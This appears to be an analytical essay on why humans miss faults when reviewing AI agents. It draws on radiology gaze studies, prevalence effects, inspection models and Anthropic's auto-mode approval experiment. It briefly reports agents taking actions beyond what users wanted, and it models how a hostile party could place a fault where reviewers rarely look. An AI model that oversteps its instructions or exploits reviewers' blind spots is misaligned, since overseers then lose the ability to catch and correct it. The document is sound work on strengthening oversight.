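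*Attune* also reports that people watched a robot steadily when they understood what it was trying to do, and more passively when they didn't. If supervisors of software agents behave the same way, their attention may slacken when the agent does something they can't explain, and those moments are often the ones worth checking. In Tang and colleagues' study, though, supervisors often stopped a task when the agent did something they hadn't expected. This may be because an unexpected action is easier to recognise than an unclear one, which can pass for normal work.

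One in five of Tang and colleagues' supervisors failed to avoid the pre-ticked consent box, and nobody knows whether they never looked at it or read it and thought it harmless. The missing gaze recordings would answer this, but researchers would also need to store the page's layout at every moment, because the page keeps changing while the agent works. A fixation near the right-hand edge could have landed on the consent box or on whatever occupied that spot a second earlier.

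## Looking at a fault without recognising it: evidence from radiology

Researchers have recorded radiologists' gaze since the 1970s, while studies of agents still lack recordings of this kind. They show doctors scans with tumours in known places, record where the doctors look, and check which tumours they report. On chest X-rays, doctors look at most of the tumours they fail to report.

### Sorting misses by gaze time

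Kundel and Nodine sorted missed lung nodules (small round growths that can be cancer) into three types of error. In a search error, the radiologist never looked within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. In a recognition error, the radiologist looked there for less than 600 milliseconds, and in a decision error, for longer. The method assumes that radiologists move on quickly from a nodule they don't recognise, but keep looking at a spot while deciding whether it is a nodule. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* reports that about 25% of the misses were recognition errors, 45% were decision errors, and the rest were search errors.

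Manning, Ethell and Donovan, in *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), found even fewer search errors. They tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists reading 45 chest images. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average. In 65% of the misses, they had looked at the nodule for more than a second, which Manning and colleagues treat as long enough to recognise something. Across all 81 nodules, the missed ones were about as conspicuous as the others in size, contrast and edge sharpness, so a saliency map based on those features would have done little to predict the misses.

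A more recent experiment, *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* (2026), separates signals that were too faint to see from other misses. Its six observers missed 25% of the signals because they were too faint. They missed another 11% through decision errors, 4% through recognition errors and 4% through search errors. The table leaves out the signals that were too faint and gives each type of error as a share of the remaining misses.

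| Study | Search errors | Recognition errors | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundel and Nodine | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Manning and colleagues | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* | 21% | 21% | 58% |

The line between the last two columns depends on the cut-off for viewing time. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of people checking aircraft engine blades for damage, gives the common range as 600 to 1,000 milliseconds. An inspector who looks at a crack for 800 milliseconds and doesn't report it has made a decision error if the cut-off is 600 milliseconds, but a recognition error if it is 1,000.

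The same gaze time can also mean different things depending on the viewer's expertise. Nodine and Mello-Thoms, in *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation*, found that for specialists in breast X-rays, but not for trainees, looking at a spot for a second was associated with correctly detecting a tumour. A trainee may look for just as long without being able to tell whether the spot is a tumour.

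Neither the cut-off nor the distance would transfer well to a web page. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, 2.8 degrees is about three centimetres. On a checkout page, a circle with that radius could include both the ticked box and the order total, so software using Kundel and Nodine's rule would count a look at the total as a look at the box. The 600 milliseconds is long enough for only two or three fixations, which may be enough to notice a pale spot on a lung, but most people need two or three seconds to read a ten-word consent line.

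Gaze time may still be useful as a sign of doubt. Manning and colleagues found that when radiologists correctly decided an area was clear, they took less than a second about 80% of the time. They suggest telling radiologists that the longer they deliberate before deciding nothing is there, the more likely they are to be wrong. A reviewer who spends five seconds on a consent line and then approves the order might need a similar warning, although the line may just be badly written.

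### The gorilla and the breast mass

In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five chest CT scans. A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body, and the radiologist scrolls through them. The last scan included an inserted picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, and 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

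The radiologists who missed the gorilla showed inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible because attention is on another task. They looked at the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds, so most of these misses would count as recognition errors under Kundel and Nodine's rule. They were looking for small, round, white spots, and the gorilla was not small, round or white.

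Some radiologists objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, so missing one is weak evidence about missing disease. In *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues answered this objection with a real patient's scan. They asked 50 radiologists and radiology trainees to mark every lung nodule of at least three millimetres in six scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, visible on 17 of its 66 slices, and swollen lymph nodes. When asked afterwards, 33 of the 50 (66%) said the last scan had shown no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said it had shown no sign of swollen lymph nodes.

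The true miss rate for the mass may be slightly higher. Three of the 17 people who reported it had answered "no" to at least one earlier, more general question, such as whether the last scan had seemed any different. They may have said "yes" to the later question because it named breast cancer.

In a second study, 30 other radiologists viewed the same scan online with a list of possible findings to tick. Only one missed the breast mass and three missed the lymph nodes. Williams and colleagues describe these radiologists as searching for a broader range of abnormalities, but the list included "breast mass" by name. The result therefore shows that radiologists can easily see the mass when asked about it, but not that a general instruction to look for anything unusual would have worked. The list may also have prompted false findings, because 14 of the 30 ticked pneumonia, which the researchers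 don't mention among the patient's problems.

An approval prompt such as "Check that everything looks right" doesn't tell the user at the checkout what to look for. A company can name the fault in the prompt, as in "Has the shop pre-ticked any boxes?", but only if it has thought of that fault beforehand.

Location probably mattered as well. The lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, where the radiologists were looking for nodules, and the mass was outside it. More than twice as many people missed the mass, even though it was far larger. However, the two findings also look different, and the study used only one patient's scan.

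Searching an area more thoroughly doesn't always lead people to find more in it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which radiologists viewed abdominal scans after hearing that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the donated organ more thoroughly, but the number of abnormalities they found did not differ significantly between the organs. On average, they found fewer than half of the abnormalities.

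Hults and colleagues also question whether all of these misses count as inattentional blindness. The term applies only when people have no reason to expect the item, and radiologists know that they should report a tumour wherever it is. If they were giving some attention to other diseases throughout, they had too little attention to divide among them all. The result for the patient is the same, but the remedy may differ. Measures of attention and memory predict how well people divide their attention, so employers could select for those abilities, but the same measures hardly predict who will notice something truly unexpected.

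### Missing a sentence in a report

Reviewers of agents often read text, and people can overlook a sentence much as they overlook a tumour. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and 12 minutes to note any abnormalities and suggest what to do next. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For half of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* telling the reader not to blink. For the others, it was a normal finding from an eye examination, "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light", in the middle of a description of the patient's bones.

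Of the physicians given the *Doctor Who* line, 75% noticed it. Only 22% of the others mentioned the sentence about pupils, but this probably understates how many noticed it. Kates and colleagues counted only people who marked or mentioned the sentence, and some may have thought it odd but not mentioned it because a normal eye examination is harmless.

Even so, the gap matters to anyone reading an agent's log. A line that fits the log's style but describes the wrong thing doesn't stand out the way nonsense does. If an agent buying bin bags wrote "Accepted the default sharing preferences" between "Entered delivery address" and "Selected standard shipping", the line would look much like those around it.

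People also rely on what somebody else has already written. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) summarises a review of 1,269 errors discussed at case conferences in a US Army medical centre. In 6% of them, the radiologist had uncritically accepted an earlier report and repeated its mistake. A reviewer who trusts the agent's summary of a page takes the same risk, and has less reason to trust it than the radiologist had to trust the earlier report, because the agent is describing its own work.

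### What expertise did and didn't protect against

In Drew's study, radiologists were much better than untrained people at finding nodules. Four of the 24 radiologists and none of the 25 untrained people noticed the gorilla, so radiologists may also have been slightly better at noticing it, but too few people saw it for the comparison to be reliable.

Among radiologists, experience made no visible difference. Those who missed the breast mass had worked about as long as those who saw it and had found about as many nodules. Chest imaging specialists did no better than the rest. A much larger survey also suggests that experience does not help. In it, 699 anaesthetists and trainees viewed a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 (4.9%) reported it. The rate was 5.4% among people with up to five years' experience and 2.7% among those with 16 years or more, although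 only two people in the more experienced group reported it.

Studies outside medicine are more mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Skilled basketball players were also more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a game. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) argues that expertise can make inattentional blindness worse. A plausible reason is that experts learn what they can safely ignore.

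The gun may explain some of the disagreement. Police officers have learned to look for weapons during a traffic stop, so a gun isn't entirely unexpected to an experienced officer. Hults and colleagues suggest that training could help by changing what people look for, so that they come to expect items they previously didn't. That would fit the result that programmers supervising a coding agent caught more silent defects after learning that they had missed some. A user who has seen a few pre-ticked consent boxes may start looking for them, but would probably be no better at spotting a kind of fault they had never met.

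### Finding one fault and missing the next

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another one in the same image. This is usually called satisfaction of search, because researchers originally thought radiologists were satisfied with the first finding and stopped looking too soon. Later evidence contradicted that explanation, and some researchers now prefer the name "subsequent search misses".

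*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports that radiologists in a study of chest X-rays by Samuel and colleagues had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. This suggests that most of the misses did not happen because the radiologists stopped searching too soon. In another chest X-ray study, by Berbaum and colleagues, 35% of these misses were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. The pattern depends on the task. For some X-ray examinations of the abdomen, most of the misses were search errors. When people without medical training looked for faint letter Ts among Ls, search errors were the largest group, at 38%. Another 24% seemed to occur because remembering the first target used up some of the memory needed to find the second.

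In the US Army review, satisfaction of search accounted for 22% of the errors, second only to plain failures to report a visible abnormality (42%). Doctors classified these cases afterwards, without gaze recordings, so they could see that a radiologist had reported one problem and missed another, but not whether finding the first had caused the miss.

Suppose the user at the checkout notices that the agent has put two packs of bin bags in the cart instead of one, and corrects the number. If they behave like radiologists, they are now more likely to approve the order without noticing the ticked box than if the cart had been right. Nobody has tested this with agents, and there is some evidence against it. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure. But that failure was in an earlier task, whereas satisfaction of search concerns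 two faults in the same image, so both effects could be real.

### Large scans and small targets

A finished agent run is more like a CT scan than an X-ray, because it is a stack of screenshots containing far more than anyone will look at. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports a study that tracked radiologists' gaze as they looked for nodules in chest CT scans. They searched for an average of three minutes and 16 seconds and covered only 26.7% of the lung tissue.

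The scans contained 157 nodules. Each radiologist's gaze passed near 86 to 143 of them, and each radiologist found 47 to 114. The radiologist who found the fewest had looked near 100 nodules, so 57 of the misses were search errors and the other 53 were nodules within the searched area. Another radiologist looked near 124 and found 103, missing 33 through search errors and 21 within the searched area. Radiologists who covered more of the lung tended to find more nodules, but the relationship was moderate.

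Covering a quarter of the lung isn't necessarily careless. That quarter contained about three-quarters of the nodules, so the radiologists were clearly not looking at random. Learning which parts of an image to skip is a normal part of becoming an expert. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* compares it to looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen, where it makes sense not to start with the floor. But the skill depends on nodules appearing in the usual places, whereas a shop can put a consent box anywhere on a page.

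How people move through a stack of slices also affects what they miss. Drew's group found that some radiologists, called "drillers", kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the slices. Others, called "scanners", scrolled slowly and looked around each slice. Search errors made up 60% of the scanners' misses and 30% of the drillers', according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* (2021). A reviewer could "drill" through an agent's run by watching one spot, such as the cart, across all the screenshots. That might reveal an item appearing unexpectedly, but it wouldn't help them notice a box that was on only one page.

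Small targets are especially easy to overlook. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (2019) describes a study of layered breast scans in which people looked for either masses or tiny specks of calcium. They had usually looked at the masses they missed, but about half of the errors with specks were search errors. A tick box is more like a speck than a mass, so search errors may be more common on web pages than the chest X-ray figures suggest.

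The same review describes a display that takes the viewer on a virtual flight through the colon. With this display, search errors almost disappeared, and most misses were recognition errors. Watch mode is somewhat similar, because the agent takes the reviewer through the task and the reviewer's eyes follow the cursor. A reviewer could look at every field the agent fills in and still not recognise that an entry is wrong.

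Coverage estimates need caution because they depend on how much people can take in around each fixation. For lung nodules, one study estimated the most useful radius at 3.5 degrees. In another, people saw X-rays for only 300 milliseconds, and detection fell by half when the nodule was five degrees from where they were looking. A circle with a radius of five degrees has more than three times the area of one with a radius of 2.8 degrees, so two researchers using different radii could get very different coverage figures from the same recording. Small print needs a much smaller circle than a nodule. Comparisons between two designs are more reliable than absolute figures, as long as the same circle suits both.

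Asking people where they looked cannot replace eye tracking. In an experiment by Võ and colleagues, people looked at a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when guessing where somebody else would have looked. A reviewer may therefore sincerely report having checked the whole page when they did not.

### Does a second look help?

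A second look will catch most of what the first one missed if people miss things at random, but it won't help if something about an item makes them miss it every time. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) presents a way to tell these two kinds of error apart by showing people the same displays twice.

Their participants searched for a letter T among Ls. Each person saw several hundred displays, half of them with a T, and each display appeared twice at unpredictable points in the session. The researchers then calculated three numbers for each person: the share of Ts missed the first time (*P*₁), the share missed the second time (*P*₂) and the share missed both times (*P*₁₂). If the misses are random, *P*₁₂ should equal *P*₁ × *P*₂. If they are completely repeatable, it should equal the smaller of *P*₁ and *P*₂. For anything in between, the share of targets that the person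 would miss every time is

*d* = (*P*₁₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₁₂)

Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of faults on each of two looks. If the misses are random, they miss only 4% both times, and a third look would reduce that to 0.8%. But if they miss 12% both times, then *d* = (0.12 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.12), which is about 0.11. The reviewer will keep missing about 11% of the faults however often they look, so a third look would only reduce the misses from 12% to about 11%.

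When the letters were white on plain grey, the misses were almost entirely random. Li and colleagues then put letters of varying brightness on a mottled background, roughly like a breast X-ray. People still missed clear letters mostly at random, but they tended to miss the same faint letters again.

Grey text on a checkout page is faint in the same way, so a user who overlooks it once is likely to overlook it again. Position could have the same effect. Li and colleagues point out that people who habitually ignored one corner of the display would miss the same targets each time. They saw no sign of this with the clear letters, but the letters were placed at random, so people had no reason to favour one part of the display. Web users have much stronger habits about where to look, so they may well miss the same things each time in regions they neglect.

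Everyone in the experiment knew they were looking for a T, so it can't show whether people repeat the misses that come from looking for something else. They probably do, because a radiologist who rechecked the scan to count nodules would have no more reason to notice the breast mass than before, whereas nearly all the radiologists with a list of findings saw it. For this kind of miss, a second look is likely to help only if the reviewer has a new question in mind.

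Something about the display can change instead. In a further experiment, drawing a box around every letter reduced the repeatable misses, but a dot jumping around the screen and a frame moving steadily across it made no difference. (A later section covers marks of this kind, including the software that marks suspicious spots for radiologists.)

Brady describes a study in which three radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without knowing what the original reports had said. They had major disagreements with 26% of the reports their colleagues had written and 32% of their own. Some of these disagreements were about what a finding meant, so the figures aren't rates of missed findings. But they do suggest that much expert error is random, and that a second reading by the same person is more useful than it sounds. A different person might also help if their blind spots are different,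 but two users who both skip the grey print at the edge of the page would gain much less from checking each other's work.

### Reading a gaze map of a screen

A company that tested its review window with an eye tracker would get a map of where people had looked. The radiology results suggest that this map would be more reliable for showing what reviewers had missed than what they had properly checked. In the CT study, the radiologists' gaze came close to 990 of the 992 nodules they correctly reported, although they presumably had to look at a nodule to mark it, which would raise that figure. A review tool could therefore justifiably warn that a reviewer has skipped a region. But because radiologists also look at many of the tumours they miss, the tool should not record a region as checked just because a reviewer's gaze passed over it.

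The percentages from radiology are much less likely to carry over. Radiologists train for years, know what the diseases look like and search images that don't change. A user supervising a shopping agent has no training, may not know what a fault would look like and can lose the page when the agent next clicks. These differences should make search errors more common on screens than on chest X-rays. Decision errors may be more common too, because a radiologist who sees a large breast mass knows it is serious, while many people who read a consent line don't know what the shop will do with their details.

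The experiments also contained far more disease than ordinary screening does. Half of the scans in the breast mass study had nodules, often ten or more, so the radiologists had good reason to keep searching.

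## How rarity, repetition and limited time raise the miss rate

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Someone supervising a reliable shopping agent might see 100 orders go through before one goes wrong, so they have less reason to keep searching than the radiologists in the breast mass study did.

### Looking for tools in cluttered pictures

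Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People with no screening experience looked at a long series of pictures and said whether each contained a tool. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later review from Wolfe's laboratory, explains that the objects overlapped and were hard to make out, as they often are in X-rays. According to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

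One explanation is that after hundreds of pictures without a tool, people have learned that "no" is nearly always right, so they stop searching before they have looked at everything. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports this, reporting that people fixate fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. If people reviewing agents do the same, they will neglect more of the screen as the agent gets more reliable.

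The other explanation is that people demand more evidence. Someone who notices a shape that might be a spanner wants to be surer before saying "yes", because so few pictures contain one. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, has a measure for this. It starts from the hit rate *H* (the share of targets people report) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of empty pictures in which they report one):

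sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Sensitivity measures how well people can tell targets from everything else, and a higher criterion means that they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

When Fleck and Mitroff repeated the tool search, misses rose from 10% to 31% and false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools went from half of the pictures to 2%. With these averages, the two formulas give a sensitivity of 3.74 for common tools and 3.73 for rare ones, and a criterion that rises from 0.59 to 1.37. People could tell tools from other objects equally well when tools were rare, but they said "yes" less readily.

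Later studies mostly had similar results. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller than their average because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

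The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. A user who approves an order usually hears nothing more about it, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect for people reviewing an agent's work. But users may well take the silence as confirmation that the order was fine.

The criterion can't fully separate the two explanations, because someone who stops searching before reaching the tool also says "no". Gaze recordings can, and they suggest that both are right. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which people often missed rare targets because they never fixated them. When people did fixate a rare target, they were more likely to dismiss it than a common one. Slowing people down doesn't solve the problem, since miss rates stayed fairly high when Wolfe's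 group penalised fast answers with "speeding tickets".

Dewis and colleagues propose that people also miss targets because they get bored and think about something else. Their 60 participants each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either half or a tenth of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In models that included these reports, the T's rarity added little to most predictions of accuracy. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect.

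In their data, rarity clearly increased reported mind wandering only when the display contained a T. This is puzzling because nobody could know in advance whether a T would be there, so people's minds should have wandered equally often with and without one. People who had just found a T may have concluded that they must have been concentrating, which would make mind wandering look more important than it is.

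### Trained screeners, radiologists and a dissenting result

Training doesn't remove the effect. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with newly trained airport screeners, who checked five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when the objects were rare again. Practice may explain some of this, because the easier set came late. (A later section covers planting test items to get the same benefit.)

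The result for radiologists is more direct because it uses the same images twice. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe took 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer. Radiologists read them as a batch, and the researchers also slipped them into the hospital's normal work over many months, with the radiologists' consent. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the batch and 30% in normal work. Normal work also differs from a test session in other ways, such as interruptions, so the rarity of cancer there may not explain the whole increase.

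Fleck and Mitroff interpret the effect differently. In their version of the tool search, ten of the 20 participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. This group missed 4% of the tools when half the pictures had one, and 10% when only 2% of the pictures did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before corrections, the group had missed 8% and 27%. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that in many misses, people notice the tool but have already pressed "no" out of habit. They also cite a 2003 study by David Gur and colleagues that found no significant prevalence effect in radiologists.

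Their experiment shows that people can catch many of their own misses. But it was small, and misses still more than doubled, so it doesn't show that the effect disappears. Radiologists also spend far longer on each image than the two or three seconds people took in the experiment, so slips of the hand are unlikely to explain the cancers missed in the hospital.

Slips could easily happen with approval prompts, though, because the user clicks the same button again and again. A short delay before the agent acts would let users take back a click they regret, but it wouldn't help someone who hadn't noticed the problem.

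### What factory inspectors miss

Manufacturers have studied inspection errors for about a century. A 2017 paper by See, Drury and colleagues, *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, reports that inspectors can make as few as about one error in 1,000 on very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Most inspection tasks are more complicated and have error rates of 20% to 30%. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms. In liquid penetrant testing, which uses a dye to reveal surface cracks, recent studies found detection rates of only around 50%.

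The 20% to 30% range comes from a 1975 publication and covers very different products, so it is weak evidence about any particular review screen. It does show that a miss rate of one in four is ordinary for people whose whole job is checking. Agent companies would also find it hard to identify good reviewers in advance. Ann Speed studied more than 1,000 US airport screeners and found no test, or group of tests, that explained more than 4% of the variation in their accuracy.

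Colin Drury, another co-author, divides inspection into search and decision. An inspector first has to find a scratch and then judge whether it is bad enough to reject the part. See and colleagues describe search as the part least likely to be done very well. With chest X-rays, by contrast, radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed. A reviewer who knows what a ticked consent box means but has a whole page to check is probably more like the factory inspector, for whom search is the harder part.

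### How the chance of finding a fault grows with time

Drury's model includes a formula for search. Suppose that a reviewer's eyes move around the checkout page without a plan. Each fixation lasts 0.4 seconds and has one chance in 50 of landing close enough to the ticked box to read its label. The chance that the reviewer still hasn't seen the box after *n* fixations is (49/50)ⁿ, which shrinks by the same proportion with every look. In terms of time, the chance of having found it is very nearly

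*p* = 1 − exp(−*t*/τ)

where *t* is the time spent searching. The time constant τ is the length of a fixation divided by its chance of success, in this case 0.4 ÷ (1/50) = 20 seconds. A smaller box or a less popular position would make τ longer. (A later section applies the formula to positions that a hostile party has chosen.)

The formula assumes that people don't keep track of where they have looked. A perfectly systematic reviewer would cover the same page in 50 fixations and always find the box within 20 seconds, while an unplanned search has only a 63% chance of finding it in that time. Inspection data usually fit the formula well.

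Finding the box isn't enough, because the reviewer also has to recognise it as a problem. If the chance of that is *d*, the formula becomes

*p* = *d*(1 − exp(−*t*/τ))

and *d* is a ceiling that no amount of searching can raise. With τ at 20 seconds and *d* at 0.8, the chances are:

| Time on the page | Has looked at the box | Has looked and recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 22% | 18% |
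| 20 seconds | 63% | 51% |
| 60 seconds | 95% | 76% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

In watch mode, the reviewer can look at a page only until the agent's next click. If the page is up for five seconds, this reviewer will catch the box less than a fifth of the time, however conscientious they are. With an approval prompt or a finished record, reviewers choose how long to look, but they gain very little by continuing after the first minute.

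Rarity can lower both parts of the formula. If, after months without a fault, the same user spends 10 seconds instead of 20 and becomes less suspicious, so that *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the chance of catching the box drops from 51% to 24%. With *d* at 0.6, forcing the user to spend longer could not raise that chance above 60%.

In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger tested this kind of model on 416 airport screeners. Each screener judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. They counted how many bombs each screener had correctly reported by each moment and fitted a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. They interpreted the rise as reflecting search and the level it reaches as reflecting the limit on decisions. On average, the curves accounted for about 80% of the variation.

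This support is weaker than it seems, because a running count of correct answers always rises and then levels off, whatever people were doing before they answered. Ghylin and colleagues chose curve-fitting as a cheaper alternative to eye tracking, so they had no eye-movement recordings to check whether the screeners who missed a bomb had looked at it.

The 82 screeners who had completed a computer training course found bombs more often and faster (5.7 seconds on average against 9.1). Screeners spent about as long on bags in which they missed a bomb as on bags they correctly cleared. A company that logged only how long users spent on each approval of an agent's action might therefore be unable to tell a miss from a sound decision.

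### One dangerous command among many

The largest experiment on approving an agent's actions is Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code's approval prompts show the user a command, a line of text that the computer will carry out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people answering these prompts with auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks those it judges too risky.

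A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

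The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode had allowed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. The prevalence effect would produce a decline like this, as each harmless prompt makes danger seem less likely, but so would tiredness or clicking out of habit. Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers, since those who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than careful ones, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear.

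The article also reports that customers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that customers scrutinise plans more closely than single commands.

Users may do so, but these two percentages can't show it. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. People can also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts, which is better evidence that users find the prompts a nuisance.

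On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Claude Code goes back to the old prompts if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

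### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic designed the test and sells the product that won. The article describes the commands as "clearly dangerous" without listing them, so outsiders can't judge whether they suited the automated check. The check does worse on less obvious cases. The earlier post reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic also wrote in that post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

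The experiment also counts only catches, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. A fair comparison would count false alarms too, but the article gives none for the testers. The earlier post reports that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's own use, so auto mode is unlikely to have scored 89% just by blocking many actions.

Ordinary users protecting their own work might do better than the testers, who had less to lose. The files weren't the testers' own, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a study environment could do real damage. The vendor also paid them to finish a coding task, and refusing a command might have slowed them down.

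Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, and a model graded the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Nobody tracked the testers' eyes, so it is unclear how many clicked without reading the command and how many read it but didn't understand what it would do.

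It is also unclear how the result would carry over to a computer-use agent. The tester could see the whole danger in the text of the prompt, whereas a prompt at the checkout might leave out the ticked box. On the other hand, most shoppers understand a checkout page better than a line of code.

An automated check could also miss the box at checkout. The check in the earlier post received only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withheld the results of those actions, including web pages, so that hostile text in them couldn't influence the check. A check built the same way for a shopping agent would receive the click on "Place order", which the user asked for, but no image of the box.

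Even with these reservations, the gap between the testers' 13.6% and auto mode's 89% is too wide to dismiss for commands of this kind. Adding human review to auto mode would also have helped little. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so blocking every command that either refused would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People might do better if they saw only the actions that an automated check had flagged. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check flags 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the safe ones. It would flag about five of every 1,000 commands, and roughly 18% of those flagged would be dangerous. A user who saw only these would have far fewer prompts to read and much more reason to read each one. The prevalence effect suggests that they would miss fewer of the dangerous commands they saw, although Anthropic's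 experiment didn't test this.

### The approval game

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about one threat in three. Players missed 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

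The two results don't contradict each other. The game's players had more reason to be suspicious than Anthropic's testers. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, while the testers had one planted command in a whole session. Players also knew that threats were coming, lost points for approving them, and had chosen to play a game about security, many of them probably after seeing it on a technology forum. The commands were different too, and the time limit should have made the game harder, so the difference between the two miss rates doesn't isolate the effect of rarity or any other factor.

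Players' suspicion also led to false alarms. They blocked one routine command, which deletes files that the computer can rebuild, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Comparisons within the game are more reliable, because the rules were the same for every command. Players most often missed a request to run a script with a harmless-sounding name, which had a miss rate of 64.7%. The agent's log, just above the approval prompt, included the script's contents, which showed that it would send data to an outside address. Wauters suggests that players weren't reading the log closely. Some may have read it and seen nothing wrong, since sending usage data to an outside service is common in software. But if Wauters is right, people under time pressure can neglect even the text directly above the approval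 button.

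## When a hostile party can choose the location

Radiologists can reasonably skip much of a lung scan because nodules tend to appear in the same places, and disease doesn't move in response to radiologists' habits. On a web page, however, a shop that profits from a ticked box chooses where to put it, and can move it if customers start to notice.

When faults are accidents, such as an agent typing the wrong postcode, a reviewer takes little risk by neglecting a region where they are rare. But a hostile party who controls where a fault appears can choose a region because reviewers neglect it, so a company's records of its agent's own mistakes are a poor guide to where reviewers need to look.

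The shop can choose a location only within its own page, and a stranger who comments on a page controls only the comment.

### The worst region

Suppose the checkout page has four regions. All the numbers are invented.

| Region | Share of accidental faults | Chance that the reviewer catches a fault there |
|---|---|---|
| Order summary | 40% | 90% |
| Delivery form | 30% | 70% |
| Product details | 20% | 40% |
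| Right-hand margin | 10% | 10% |

The reviewer catches 66% of accidental faults (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1). A company that tested its review window with typical agent mistakes would report that figure. But if the shop knows the reviewer's habits and puts the box in the margin, the reviewer, though just as careful, catches it only 10% of the time.

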